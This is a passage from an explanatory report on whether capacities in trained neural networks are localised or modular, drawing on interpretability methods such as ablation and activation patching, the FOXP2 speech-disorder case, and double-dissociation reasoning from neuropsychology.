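# Localisation and Modularity of Functions in Trained Neural Networks

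## What it means to say that a function is localised or modular

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, which a training procedure adjusts step by step until the network does well at some task, such as predicting the next word of a text. The people who build the network choose the procedure and the data, but not which part of the network will do what. Researchers therefore have to run experiments to find out whether its capacities end up in separate places, such as grammar in one and arithmetic in another. This research is called mechanistic interpretability.

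A common experiment is to alter one part of a trained network and test what it can no longer do. Sometimes changing a few neurons, a few thousand parameters or a single number makes a capacity collapse. The capacity may reside in the altered part, but the same collapse would follow if that part only maintained something the capacity relies on, just as removing a fuse stops an oven even though the fuse doesn't produce the heat.

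### The parts of a transformer

Most of the networks in question are transformers, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. No layer replaces it. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result, so that what travels up the stack is a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one layer's step as

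$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$, Attn is the attention part of the layer, MLP is the feed-forward part, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention part has added its output. The formula leaves out a rescaling step called normalisation. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token.

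Attention moves information from one position in the text to another. Each layer contains several attention heads that run in parallel. For each position, a head computes a proportion for each token in the text, mixes information from the tokens in those proportions, and adds the mixture to the stream. The feed-forward layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, whose entries are the neurons. It then passes each entry through a simple non-linear function (one common choice turns negative numbers into zero) and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the size of the stream.

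A weight, or parameter, is a matrix entry that is set during training and then stays the same for every input. An activation is the value that a neuron, head or layer takes on a particular input. A *component* is anything in the network that a researcher can change separately: a weight, a neuron, a head, a whole layer, or a direction in activation space, meaning a fixed combination of many activations. Directions count as components because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so it may be the wrong unit to study.

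Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can remove one head's contribution without removing the others. But every later layer receives the altered sum as input, so the change can affect all of them. This makes it less surprising that a small change to a transformer can have a large effect.

### Four claims that get run together

Suppose a researcher announces "the arithmetic neurons" of a language model. At least four different claims might stand behind the phrase.

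The weakest claim is selectivity, which means that the neurons respond more strongly to arithmetic than to other text. Recording activations on both kinds of input is enough to show this, but without an intervention on the model, it does not show whether the model uses the response. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position*, a paper on causal claims in interpretability, that a classifier trained on a layer's activations may detect a concept that the model's computation does not use.

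Arithmetic is sensitive to a set of neurons if changing them makes the model worse at arithmetic. This is a causal fact about the model, but it doesn't show what the neurons do, and arithmetic might be equally sensitive to many other components that nobody tested.

A capacity is localised if it depends on a small, identifiable set of components. Showing this requires testing the rest of the network as well. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing the chosen components with random sets of the same size. If removing forty random neurons does as much damage as removing the forty chosen ones, the test has not shown that the capacity is localised there.

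Modularity is a stronger claim than localisation. A module is a set of components that carries out the computation specific to one capacity and can be removed with little harm to other capacities. A localised capacity may fail either condition. The components it depends on may serve many other capacities too. Or they may be a regulatory point, which sets the conditions under which other parts work, while the computation specific to the capacity happens elsewhere. For example, a component might keep the numbers in the residual stream within the range that later layers can handle.

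Papers often word their findings in ways that suggest a stronger claim than their methods support. Joshi and colleagues compared what the method behind each of 186 claims in 50 papers could establish with what the claim's wording ("encodes", "mediates", "the circuit") would normally assert. Roughly half the claims could be read as stronger than the method supports, which they attribute more to unsettled vocabulary than to bad experiments. Lin and Liu (2026) make a similar complaint in *Position*. They checked ten papers for a section stating the assumptions under which an intervention identifies a single mechanism, and found none. They also found none in a further thirty, but for those the coders had only titles, abstracts and publication details, which would be unlikely to reveal such a section. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, so the counts don't estimate how common the omission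 is across the field.

### Fodor's module and a looser one

The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the word *module* a demanding sense in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) sets out his nine marks of a modular system. Such a system handles a narrow class of inputs, runs automatically and fast, and produces simple outputs. Its intermediate steps are closed to the rest of the mind, and it has a fixed place in the brain, a typical pattern of breakdown and a typical course of development. Fodor considered the ninth mark, informational encapsulation, the most important. An encapsulated system cannot draw on information stored elsewhere while it works. For example, two equal lines in a visual illusion still look unequal after the viewer has measured them. To count as modular, a system must have most of the nine marks to an appreciable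 degree.

Fodor's list of module properties does not transfer well to transformers. In the standard design every component runs on every token, so speed and automatic operation do not distinguish one component from another. The design also encapsulates no component, because every head and feed-forward layer takes its input from the same residual stream, to which all earlier components have added. Training may still leave a component insensitive to most of what the stream contains.

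Later writers loosened the concept. The philosopher Peter Carruthers dropped encapsulation and eventually most of the other marks. In *Modularity in Cognition*, Barrett and Kurzban (2006) argued that a module should be defined by its functional specialisation, that is, by which operations it performs on which information. A system could therefore lack one of Fodor's marks and still be a module. They meant specialisation by natural selection, and they thought it more useful to ask what a system computes than whether it is modular.

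The two-part definition above keeps Barrett and Kurzban's functional idea without the evolutionary part, and adds Fodor's requirement that damage to a module should be selective. This makes it stricter than theirs, because specialised machinery that shares most of its parts with other capacities could count as a module under their definition but not under this one. Brain research has also had to deal with shared machinery. The fusiform face area, once a candidate for a region dedicated to faces, also becomes active when people look at cars and birds, so a function can have a definite location and still share it with other functions.

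### Removing a component

Ablation means removing a component's contribution. The rest of the network still needs an input in that position, so the researcher has to substitute a value, and the choice of value affects the result.

In zero ablation, one sets a component's activation to zero while the model runs on the task, then compares the score with the intact model's. (Setting a weight to zero is the same operation on a parameter.) The method is simple, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that zero is an arbitrary value to the model. If a neuron's activation is close to 6 on every input, training has fitted all later layers to that 6, so a zero gives them an abnormal signal rather than no signal.

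Mean ablation replaces a component's activation with its average over a set of reference inputs. Resampling ablation replaces it with the activation from one other input, and repeats this over many such inputs. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) observes that mean ablation measures the effect of the average activation, whereas resampling averages the effects of many real ones. If a component only takes the values +1 and −1, equally often, mean ablation inserts 0, a value the later layers have never received from it, while resampling inserts only values that the component actually takes.

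*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) notes that both methods delete the information that varies across the reference inputs and preserve whatever is constant across them. For example, if all the reference inputs are English sentences, ablation preserves whatever the component contributes about the text being English.

Ablation can damage a model's performance both by removing information and by supplying a misleading replacement. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) separates the two effects by searching for the constant replacement that does the least damage. No constant carries information about the input, so if zero ablation does more damage than the best constant, the excess must come from the misleading value. Li and Janson call this effect spoofing, and it may account for most of the damage when a model collapses under zero ablation.

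### Copying activations between runs

Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another run, chosen to differ in a single respect. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the following procedure. The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", overwriting the activation at one component with the saved one, and compares the logits for "Rome" and "Paris". If the output moves towards Paris, the component carried some information about the landmark. The experimenter repeats this for every component of interest. Both prompts are in English and ask for the location of a building, so the patch doesn't disturb whatever handles those shared features, whereas zeroing the same component would disturb all of it.

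One run per component is expensive in a large model, and attribution patching replaces the many runs by an estimate. One runs the model once on each prompt and records the activations. A backward pass, the calculation that training also uses, then gives for every component the rate at which the output measure $M$ changes when its activation $h$ moves slightly. The estimated effect of a patch is that rate times the distance between the two recorded activations:

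$$\text{effect} \approx \frac{\partial M}{\partial h}\,\bigl(h_{\text{clean}} - h_{\text{corrupt}}\bigr)$$

Barez and colleagues describe the version for connections between components, which scores all of them with two forward passes and one backward pass. It assumes that the output responds linearly, so the estimate can be far off when the output responds steeply at first and then levels off, or when two components matter only together. It is best used to shortlist connections, which actual patching can then check.

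### Why sufficiency does not establish necessity

Patching can run in two directions. Denoising copies an activation from a clean run, where the model gives the right answer, into a corrupted run, where it doesn't, and tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the answer. Noising copies an activation from the corrupted run into the clean one and tests whether the original activation was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda use a circuit in which component C produces the output from A and B to show that neither result follows from the other.

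If C needs both A and B, corrupting A alone breaks the answer, but restoring A alone doesn't repair it, because B is still corrupted. A is therefore necessary but not sufficient. If C needs only one of the two, restoring A alone repairs the answer, and corrupting A alone changes nothing, because B is still intact. A is then sufficient but not necessary. Trained transformers can contain both arrangements. For example, the second occurs when one attention head backs up another.

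*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) states the difference as a theorem about a simplified one-layer model. Copying component $i$'s activation from input $x_A$ into the run on $x_B$ has an effect of size $\beta_i\delta_i$, where $\beta_i$ is how strongly the component acts on the part that receives its signal and $\delta_i$ is the difference between its activations on the two inputs. The effect of deleting the component depends on $\beta_i\alpha_i(x_B)$, where $\alpha_i(x_B)$ is its activation on $x_B$. Without further assumptions, neither quantity bounds the other. In the paper's example of redundancy, copying any single component flips the output, while deleting any single one moves the output only halfway to a flip.

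The formula also implies that patching alone can miss a regulatory point, such as a component that supplies a fixed setting. If the component has the same large activation on both inputs, its contrast is zero, so patching between those inputs has no effect, even though deleting the component may make the whole computation fail. Deletion alone would make it look as if the capacity were located in that component.

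A sufficiency test can also miss earlier components that the model needs, because a component patched late in the network carries the results of what came before it. In Heimersheim and Nanda's made-up circuit for completing "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", an early head copies "Nobel" to the next position, and a later neuron turns the combination of "Nobel" and "Peace" into the answer. Restoring the neuron alone restores the answer, although the model cannot produce it without the head. According to Barez and colleagues, circuits proposed for real models are rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and typically account for 60–80% of the variance in behaviour.

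### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a network scores 90% on each of two tasks, A and B. A researcher sets three of its components to zero, one at a time.

| Component removed | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% |
| Component 1 | 45% | 88% |
| Component 2 | 47% | 44% |
| Component 3 | 89% | 50% |

Removing component 1 halves the score on A and barely changes the score on B. This shows that A is sensitive to component 1 and that B, under this ablation, is not, but it doesn't show that component 1 performs task A. Barez and colleagues define a specificity score as the effect on the target task divided by the sum of the effects on all tasks tested, which for component 1 is 45/47, or about 0.96. Part of a module for A would score that high, but so would a regulatory point that only A relies on.

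Component 2 matters for both tasks. It may compute something that both need or set a condition that both depend on, or zeroing it may have disrupted the network so badly that any task would have failed. The row is not evidence of a module for either task.

Damaging component 3 impairs task B but not task A, the reverse of the result for component 1. Together the two rows form a double dissociation, a pattern long used, and disputed, in the study of brain damage. It rules out the explanation that the first row shows only that A is more fragile and would fail first after any damage. The two tasks do depend on different components, but what those components do for them is still unknown.

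A fall to 45% accuracy means the capacity has gone if there are two possible answers, because guessing would score about 50%, but a good part of it remains if there are four and guessing would score about 25%. Accuracy also has a threshold, since each answer is either right or wrong. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that such a measure can make one contributor among many look decisive because it happens to be the one that pushes the answer across that threshold. They prefer the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers, which registers partial effects.

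### Holding the component at its average

The researcher can then restore component 1 but hold it at its average value on every input, so that its contribution no longer varies with the question. If performance on task A returns to 89%, A needed only a constant contribution from component 1, as one would expect of a regulatory point. If it stays at 46%, the component most likely carried information that varies with the input, and it remains a candidate for part of the computation.

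Both readings need checking. The average may be a value that never occurs, as with the component that takes only +1 and −1, so A can fail even though another constant would have worked. Li and Janson's search for the best constant addresses this, because if A fails even with that constant, no fixed value will work. A may also recover because other components take over the varying part within the same run.

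The test gets one case wrong whichever average the researcher uses. Suppose A is arithmetic and component 1 is a switch that is on for arithmetic and off for ordinary prose. If the researcher averages over a mixture of both kinds of text, the switch is set halfway, so arithmetic may fail and the switch looks like part of the calculation. If the researcher averages over arithmetic questions only, the switch stays on, arithmetic recovers, and the component wrongly looks like a constant.

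To detect a switch, a researcher has to swap activations between inputs. Suppose the researcher copies component 1's activation from a run on "3 + 4" into a run on "7 + 5". If the component is a switch, it was on in both runs and the answer is still 12. If it carries the content of the question, the answer should move towards 7. If the copied activation comes from a sentence of prose instead, a switch will turn arithmetic off. The researcher has to choose some pairs of inputs that keep the suspected setting the same while the content changes, and others that do the reverse, so the test can't find the setting unless the researcher already has a guess about what it is.

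Even if the answer moves towards 7, the addition may not happen in component 1. Like the neuron in the Nobel circuit, component 1 may pass on a result that earlier components computed. Path patching can narrow down the possibilities by letting a changed activation reach only one chosen recipient. This distinguishes a component that relays a signal from one that only strengthens or weakens a signal travelling by another route.

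## The FOXP2 gene and an inherited speech disorder

In a well-studied case from human genetics, a tiny change in the gene *FOXP2* disturbs speech much more than other capacities in a large London family, known in the literature as the KE family. Some newspapers described *FOXP2* as the gene for speech or for language. People use similar reasoning when they call part of a network "the arithmetic neurons", and geneticists have had more than twenty years to find out what is wrong with it.

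### The pedigree

In the late 1980s, a speech and language unit at a primary school in west London had seven pupils from one extended family. The unit referred the family to a genetics clinic. *An Extended Family with a Dominantly Inherited Speech Disorder* (Hurst, Baraitser and colleagues, 1990) described 16 affected members across three generations. Affected parents passed the disorder to about half of their children, and no unaffected member had an affected child.

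This regularity is unusual, because speech disorders that run in families normally have many contributing causes, both genetic and environmental. It would be expected if damage to one copy of a single gene caused the disorder. People carry two copies of most genes and pass one to each child, so each child of a parent with one damaged copy has a 50% chance of inheriting it.

The affected children could position their tongue and lips for a simple movement, but failed when they had to make several in a row. They said "boon" for "spoon" and "able" for "table", although they used "t" correctly in other words. Hurst and colleagues diagnosed developmental verbal dyspraxia (now called childhood apraxia of speech), a difficulty in organising the movements of speech. They also reported problems that clumsy articulation doesn't obviously explain. Some of the children called a star "sky", and took "the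 girl is chased by the horse" to mean that the girl was chasing the horse. Affected members also could not use sign language instead of talking, because they could not organise the signs.

### Articulation or grammar?

In the same year, the linguist Myrna Gopnik described the family very differently in a letter to *Nature*, *Feature-blind grammar and dysphasia* (1990). She argued that the affected members had a selective deficit in grammar, meaning that they did not form the general rules for marking features such as tense and number. Chenausky and Tager-Flusberg (2022) recount the objections that quickly followed in *The importance of deep speech phenotyping for neurodevelopmental and genetic disorders*. Fletcher pointed out that affected members sometimes produced the correct forms, and that someone who drops final consonants will lose many past-tense and plural endings whatever grammar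 they know. Vargha-Khadem and Passingham added that the affected members had trouble repeating single speech sounds and naming objects.

Gopnik, Dalalakis and colleagues (1996) gave the fullest defence of the grammatical reading in *Genetic Language Impairment*. They argued that a correct "walked" proves little, because the speaker may have memorised it as a separate word. They therefore asked people to complete sentences with the past tense of invented verbs such as "crog", which nobody could have memorised. Gopnik (1997) reported in *Message from Myrna Gopnik*, a reply to critics on a linguistics mailing list, that impaired speakers in England got 38% of these past tenses right, against 95.4% for controls. The 1996 paper gives 27% for impaired English speakers. Impaired speakers of French, Greek and Japanese, who had no connection with the KE family, also did much worse than controls.

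Gopnik and colleagues argued against both rival explanations. Bad articulation cannot turn "went" into "go", and it should not affect writing or judgements about whether a sentence is grammatical, where they found the same errors. Low intelligence did not fit either, since one affected member had a non-verbal IQ of 111 and one unaffected relative had 84. They also rejected the newspapers' version of their claim. One defective chip can crash a computer, they wrote, but nobody would say that chip explains how the computer normally works. They claimed that the disorder directly damages the ability to build a grammar, whatever else it may damage.

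### What later testing left of the grammatical reading

Further tests of the family found a much broader disorder. Vargha-Khadem, Watkins and colleagues (1995), in *Praxic and nonverbal cognitive deficits in a large family*, reported a mean non-verbal IQ of 86 in affected members and 104 in unaffected ones. An earlier report had put the affected mean at 95, and Gopnik and colleagues attributed part of the drop to revised test norms and part to the inclusion of one member with wider learning difficulties. Scores in the two groups overlap. Bacon and Rappold (2012), in *The distinct and overlapping phenotypic spectra of FOXP1 and FOXP2*, list later scores ranging from 63 to 101 in affected members and from 82 to 118 in unaffected ones. Affected members therefore score lower on average, but low non-verbal ability can't be the cause of the speech disorder, because some people have the disorder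 without it.

The movement tests separated the two groups more sharply. Affected members did as well as their unaffected relatives when asked to click their tongue or close one eye, but significantly worse when asked to make several such movements in sequence, although the task involved no words. In *Neural basis of an inherited speech and language disorder* (1998), Vargha-Khadem, Watkins and colleagues identified the core deficit as one of sequencing speech and mouth movements. Every affected member they tested, and no unaffected one, did badly at repeating words, repeating invented words, and making combinations of mouth and face movements.

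The grammatical reading also had trouble explaining some grammatical errors. Affected members sometimes said "runned" for "ran", applying the past-tense rule to a verb that doesn't take it. Gopnik and colleagues could answer that speech therapists teach such rules explicitly, so a patient may apply one consciously without having the unconscious rule that other children acquire. That is possible, but it makes their theory much harder to test on ordinary speech.

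The articulation account was not fully accepted either. Nudel and Newbury (2013) summarise in *FOXP2* a later comparison of 13 affected and 12 unaffected family members, which found that the affected members were also worse at understanding grammar and had a smaller receptive vocabulary. In a brain-imaging study, two regions involved in language and movement, Broca's area and the putamen, were less active than normal even when affected members only thought of verbs silently. Some researchers believe that the language problems result from the movement problem, but Nudel and Newbury note that the gene could in principle affect speech, language and motor control independently. The grammatical difficulties that Gopnik described are real, but the claim that they are the whole disorder, or the cause of the rest of it, has not held up.

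### From chromosome 7 to one letter of DNA

While psychologists argued about the symptoms, geneticists looked for the cause using linkage analysis. This method uses markers, which are places on the chromosomes where people's DNA differs in known ways. Stretches of DNA that lie close together usually pass from parent to child together, so a marker that affected relatives share and unaffected relatives lack is probably near the damaged gene. In the late 1990s, an analysis of 27 family members linked the disorder to one region of chromosome 7, which contained many genes.

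Researchers narrowed the search with the help of CS, a boy from another family who had a very similar speech disorder, though his parents did not. According to Fisher (2025), in *Genomic Investigations of Spoken and Written Language Abilities*, part of one of CS's copies of chromosome 7 had changed places with part of chromosome 5, and the break on chromosome 7 ran through a gene that nobody had yet identified. In 2001 the researchers reported that the same gene was damaged in a different way in the KE family. A single DNA letter in one copy had changed from G to A. All 15 affected members whose DNA they examined had the change, but none of the unaffected relatives or a group of unrelated healthy people did.

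This is strong evidence that damage to the gene causes the disorder. Many stretches of DNA could have been inherited along with the disorder in one family, but an unrelated boy with the same symptoms would be unlikely to have a break in the same gene unless the break contributed to them.

### How one letter can disturb a capacity it doesn't encode

A gene is a stretch of DNA that a cell uses as a recipe for a protein. The cell first copies the gene into a molecule called messenger RNA, a step called transcription, and then builds the protein from that copy. How much protein it makes depends largely on how often it transcribes the gene. A transcription factor is a protein that attaches to DNA and raises or lowers the transcription of other genes. *FOXP2* is a recipe for such a protein. (By convention the gene's name is in italics and the protein's is not.)

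The changed letter in the KE family replaces the amino acid arginine with histidine in the part of the FOXP2 protein that binds DNA. In cell experiments, the altered protein attached poorly to its usual targets and failed to regulate them properly. It could still pair up with normal FOXP2 protein, and since these proteins work in pairs, it might also interfere with the product of the healthy copy. Such interference isn't needed to explain the disorder, though, because halving the supply of working protein seems to be enough. CS had one broken copy, and 12 of the 17 further families that Fisher describes had variants that leave the affected copy without a working product.

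FOXP2 has many target genes. Nudel and Newbury report one study that found 175 in cells from the basal ganglia of fetal brains (deep structures that include the caudate nucleus and the putamen), 144 in cells from the inferior frontal cortex and 192 in lung cells. Another found 303 in neuron-like cells. Many of the targets in the nervous system are involved in its development or in signalling between neurons.

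A single changed letter in the gene can therefore impair speech through a long chain of effects. The altered protein binds DNA less well, so developing neurons make too much or too little of many other proteins. The researchers who found the mutation proposed that brain structures important for speech develop abnormally as a result. Brain scans fit this proposal, since the caudate nucleus is on average smaller in affected family members than in their unaffected relatives. In mice and songbirds, manipulating the gene in particular groups of neurons affects motor learning and vocal behaviour. The gene need not contain information about words, grammar or the positions of the tongue to have these effects. *FOXP2* is a regulatory point in the sense defined earlier, but it acts by shaping a growing brain, whereas a network weight enters directly into each computation.

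### Where else the gene works

*FOXP2* does not seem to exist specifically to produce speech, since it is also active elsewhere in the body and is found in other animals. Fisher lists the lung, gut, heart and pancreas among the organs where some cells use it, and Bacon and Rappold describe a role in the development of the lung, heart and oesophagus. Other mammals have versions of the gene, as do birds, reptiles, amphibians and fish.

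Yet people with one damaged copy generally have healthy lungs and hearts. Fisher's explanation is that other tissues can manage with half the normal amount of FOXP2 protein, whereas some cells in the nervous system cannot. Mice with both copies disrupted develop very slowly and die within weeks of birth, and nobody has yet reported a person with both copies disrupted. How specific the damage looks therefore depends on how much of the gene's activity is lost. Losing half mainly affects speech and language, so anyone who saw only that result could easily take the gene to be dedicated to speech.

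### Ordinary differences in language ability

The KE mutation is extremely rare, and a gene can matter in rare disorders without explaining why some healthy children are better with language than others. Mueller, Murray and colleagues tested whether *FOXP2* helps explain such differences in *Common Genetic Variants in FOXP2 Are Not Associated with Individual Differences* (2016). They gave language tests to 812 American children of widely varying ability and examined 13 places in and near the gene where people commonly differ by one letter of DNA. None of the 13 was significantly associated with language scores across the whole sample.

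One variant seemed to matter in one of the two groups in the sample, but the trend ran the other way in the second group. A third sample, from Australia, did not reproduce the association. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a variant that explained 2% of the differences in language ability, as long as the rarer form was reasonably common. It could have missed smaller effects. *Assessing the effects of common variation in the FOXP2 gene* (Hoogman, Guadalupe and colleagues, 2014) had similarly found no effect of common variants on brain structure in 1,301 adults. Earlier brain-imaging studies that reported such effects had used between 14 and 96 people.

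These results rule out the popular idea that some people talk better than others because they have a better version of *FOXP2*. They are weaker evidence about what the gene does. A gene that works equally well in nearly everyone cannot explain differences between people, even if it is essential, just as patching between two inputs cannot reveal a component that has the same activation on both. A gene that did encode some part of language could therefore give the same null result. The stronger evidence against a "gene for language" is that the protein regulates other genes and is also active in other organs.

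### What the case establishes

With few known exceptions, people need two working copies of *FOXP2* to develop normal speech. Of the 28 people from 17 families that Fisher describes, 92% had a speech disorder and 84% had a language impairment. However, people with two working copies can still have speech disorders. Mueller and colleagues estimate that only about 2% of children with severe dyspraxia have a causal *FOXP2* variant.

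The effect is also relatively specific. General cognition among the 28 ranged from average to mild intellectual disability, and seven had a severe language disorder but average non-verbal ability. The effect is not entirely specific, because about half of the 28 had some problem with fine or gross movement.

Neither fact makes *FOXP2* a module for speech. The gene adjusts the output of other genes instead of carrying out a computation specific to speech, and mice cannot live without it. The specificity may only reflect which cells are most sensitive to a shortage of the protein, so it doesn't show that the gene acts on a speech module in the brain either.

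The KE family also doesn't show that language lacks separate parts. Damage to a gene that regulates the development of several systems would produce a mixed disorder even if each system were a separate module. Other evidence suggests that some parts of language are separable. *What Causes Specific Language Impairment in Children?* (Bishop, 2006) describes a study of six-year-old twins that measured two common weaknesses in children with language impairment, one in holding speech sounds briefly in memory and the other in adding the right endings to verbs. Genes strongly influenced both weaknesses, but the two were only weakly correlated, and the analysis suggested that different genes were responsible. Separate genetic influences don't prove that there are separate modules, but they are consistent with a distinct grammatical ability of the kind Gopnik was looking for, even though the KE family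 turned out to be poor evidence for one.

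## Double dissociation in damaged brains, networks and a microprocessor

In the KE family, a mutation harmed speech far more than other capacities. Neuropsychologists, who study what people can and cannot do after brain damage, do not regard such a pattern on its own as strong evidence that two capacities have separate machinery. They also look for a patient with the reverse pattern. Together the two patients form a double dissociation, like the one between components 1 and 3 in the invented example above, which many researchers have taken as the best evidence of separate machinery. Others have checked this inference by damaging artificial systems whose workings they know.

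### Why one patient is not enough

*Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) traces the idea to the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber, who in 1955 was studying what the temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain, contribute to vision. Damage to both lobes impairs the ability to tell things apart by sight. Teuber pointed out that even if the same damage spares the ability to tell things apart by touch, the lobes may not specialise in vision. They might serve both senses, with vision more vulnerable to damage. Better evidence of specialisation would come from damage elsewhere in the brain that impaired touch and spared vision.

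HM and KF are a classic pair of patients in memory research. Surgeons removed parts of both of HM's temporal lobes, and afterwards he could not commit new events to long-term memory. He could still repeat six digits in order, or five in reverse, so his short-term memory was intact. KF, whose left parietal lobe was damaged in a severe head injury, had the opposite problem. When given two digits, he could recall only the first, yet he scored normally on a test of learning pairs of items.

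HM's case fitted the leading theory of the 1960s, in which information reaches long-term memory only through short-term memory. On that theory, long-term memory depends on everything short-term memory depends on, plus some further process, and the loss of that process alone could explain HM's case. KF's case did not fit, because someone with so little short-term memory should have learned very little. When Elizabeth Warrington first told the psychologist Tim Shallice about KF, he said that such a patient was theoretically impossible. The case helped shift opinion towards models with a second route into long-term memory.

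### When one task is simply harder

Chater and Ganis (1991), in *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes*, illustrate the weakness of a single dissociation with walking and running. Many people can walk normally but hardly run at all. Both activities use the same parts of the body, but running demands more of them. If walking takes 40% of a healthy person's lung capacity and running takes 80%, an illness that leaves 60% will prevent running without affecting walking. No loss of lung capacity can do the reverse, since anyone who has enough to run has enough to walk.

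Shallice showed in 1988 that a double dissociation can still have this problem if it is defined loosely. In the following invented example, both patients have damage to the same system. Performance on task 1 holds up under moderate damage and then drops sharply, while performance on task 2 declines steadily as damage increases.

| Capacity left | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (healthy) | 100% | 100% |
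| 70% (patient A) | 98% | 70% |
| 20% (patient B) | 5% | 20% |

Patient A is 28 points better at task 1 than at task 2, and patient B is 15 points better at task 2 than at task 1, but A has milder damage and does better than B at both tasks. Shallice therefore recommended comparing the patients with each other on each task. Each patient should do better than the other at one of the tasks, as HM and KF do. A single shared capacity cannot produce this crossover if losing capacity never improves performance, because the patient with more capacity left will do at least as well at both tasks.

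*Beyond Existence* (Kadlec and van Rooij, 2003) examines what follows from a stricter pattern, the reversed association, which the psychologists John Dunn and Kim Kirsner described in 1988. In one comparison the scores on both tasks rise together, and in another one score rises while the other falls. Dunn and Kirsner proved that a single process cannot produce this pattern if each score depends on the process monotonically, meaning that a stronger process always pushes the score in the same direction. Under that assumption, even the reversed association shows only that at least two processes are at work.

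Two tasks can show a reversed association even if they share a process and the processes are not independent. In an example adapted from Kadlec and van Rooij, task 1's score is the sum of two processes, $p_1 + p_2$, task 2's score is $p_1$ alone, and $p_2$ always equals $-p_1^2$. As $p_1$ increases, task 1's score, $p_1 - p_1^2$, rises until $p_1$ reaches 0.5 and then falls, while task 2's score keeps rising.

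### Damaging small networks

Psychologists have also tested the inference on connectionist networks, small artificial neural networks built to model human abilities. In 1994 Martha Farah used several to criticise what she called the locality assumption, which implies that damage to one part of the mind leaves the others working as before. The parts of her networks interacted fully, yet damage still produced double dissociations. However, Medler, Dawson and Kingstone observe in *Functional localization and double dissociations* (2005) that all her models relied on some specialisation that the modeller had assumed or built in.

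Plaut's *Double dissociation without modularity* (1995) studied a network that pronounced written words. Bullinaria's *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005) describes the network as having 32 units for letters, 98 for features of meaning and 61 for speech sounds, with hidden layers of ten units in between. Separate "clean-up" units helped to turn a roughly correct pattern of meaning into the exact one. After the network had learned 40 words, removing connections between the letters and the first hidden layer mainly harmed its reading of abstract words. Removing connections to the clean-up units for meaning mainly harmed its reading of concrete words. Both patterns occur in patients. PW read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete ones, whereas CAV read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete ones.

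Both sets of connections served both kinds of word. The concrete words had more features of meaning, so they relied more on the clean-up units, while the abstract words relied more on the direct connections. The two pathways and the difference between the words were both part of the design. Bullinaria thinks the only remaining disagreement is whether to call the two places modules. By this report's definition they are not modules, because neither carries out a computation specific to abstract or to concrete words.

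Medler and colleagues asked whether training alone could produce specialisation. They trained 20 networks, each with eight input units, 16 hidden units and eight output units. The main rule was to copy a string of eight binary digits. If the string began with 0000 or 1111, a sub-rule applied and the network had to flip the last three digits. They did not reserve any hidden units for the rule or the sub-rule. After training, they set one hidden unit at a time to zero. On average, 4.75 of the 16 removals in each network harmed performance on the sub-rule patterns more, and 3.9 harmed performance on the rule patterns more. The others did no harm or harmed both about equally.

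In one network they examined closely, three units encoded the sub-rule patterns, and removing any of them mainly harmed those patterns. Ten others each encoded a single digit of the input, and removing nine of these harmed the rule patterns more than the sub-rule patterns. The double dissociation therefore reflected a structure the network had learned, although a unit that encodes one digit is far from being a module for copying.

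Removing units gave a more misleading result in a second task, in which Medler and colleagues trained networks with nine hidden units to classify logical arguments. In one network, removing unit 5 caused 192 errors, all on "if … then" arguments, and removing unit 6 caused 192 errors, all on "not both … and" arguments. But activations in the intact network showed that unit 5 was tuned to both kinds of argument, which the errors alone would not have revealed.

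Such small networks may exaggerate these effects. Bullinaria, partly in earlier work with Nick Chater, trained networks on regular items, which follow a consistent pattern, and irregular ones, which don't. In a small network, one hidden unit's contribution to an output can be larger than the sum of all the contributions, because the others partly cancel out. Removing that unit then changes the output drastically, as if it were a module. In larger networks each contribution is small, and the double dissociations become single ones in which the irregular items fail first. Bullinaria estimates that avoiding the artefact can take tens or even hundreds of times as many hidden units as the task requires. But he also reports that if the irregular items are much more frequent in training than the regular ones, damage throughout a large network without modules can produce a strong double dissociation.

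Double dissociations may also arise by chance. In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, Juola and Plunkett (2000) obtained apparent double dissociations from a network with a single route and a single mechanism, and argued that they are just the tails of a bell curve. If a researcher damages many copies of such a network at random, most will be about equally bad at both tasks, but a few will be much worse at one and a few much worse at the other. Picking one copy from each tail gives a double dissociation. Something similar could happen with patients, since the best-known ones, as Bullinaria notes, are those with the clearest dissociations.

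### A memory circuit with seven gates

Chater and Ganis took a system that does have distinct parts and asked whether double dissociation would reveal them. They used an electronic circuit of the kind that stores a single bit in a computer's memory. When its control signal is on, the circuit repeats its input. When the signal is off, it ignores new input and keeps producing the last value it received, which they call rehearsal. Of the 30 disruptive lesions they list, 5 abolished only repetition, 9 only rehearsal, and 16 both.

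The circuit has no separate modules for repetition and rehearsal, although these results suggest one for each and a shared part that chooses between them. It consists of seven logic gates, simple elements that combine or invert on/off signals. Some gates let the input through or block it, and others form a loop that holds the current value. These jobs do not correspond to the two tasks, because each task needs both groups of gates. A repeated value passes through the loop on its way to the output, and a rehearsed value has to get past the input gates before the loop can hold it.

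### Three video games on one chip

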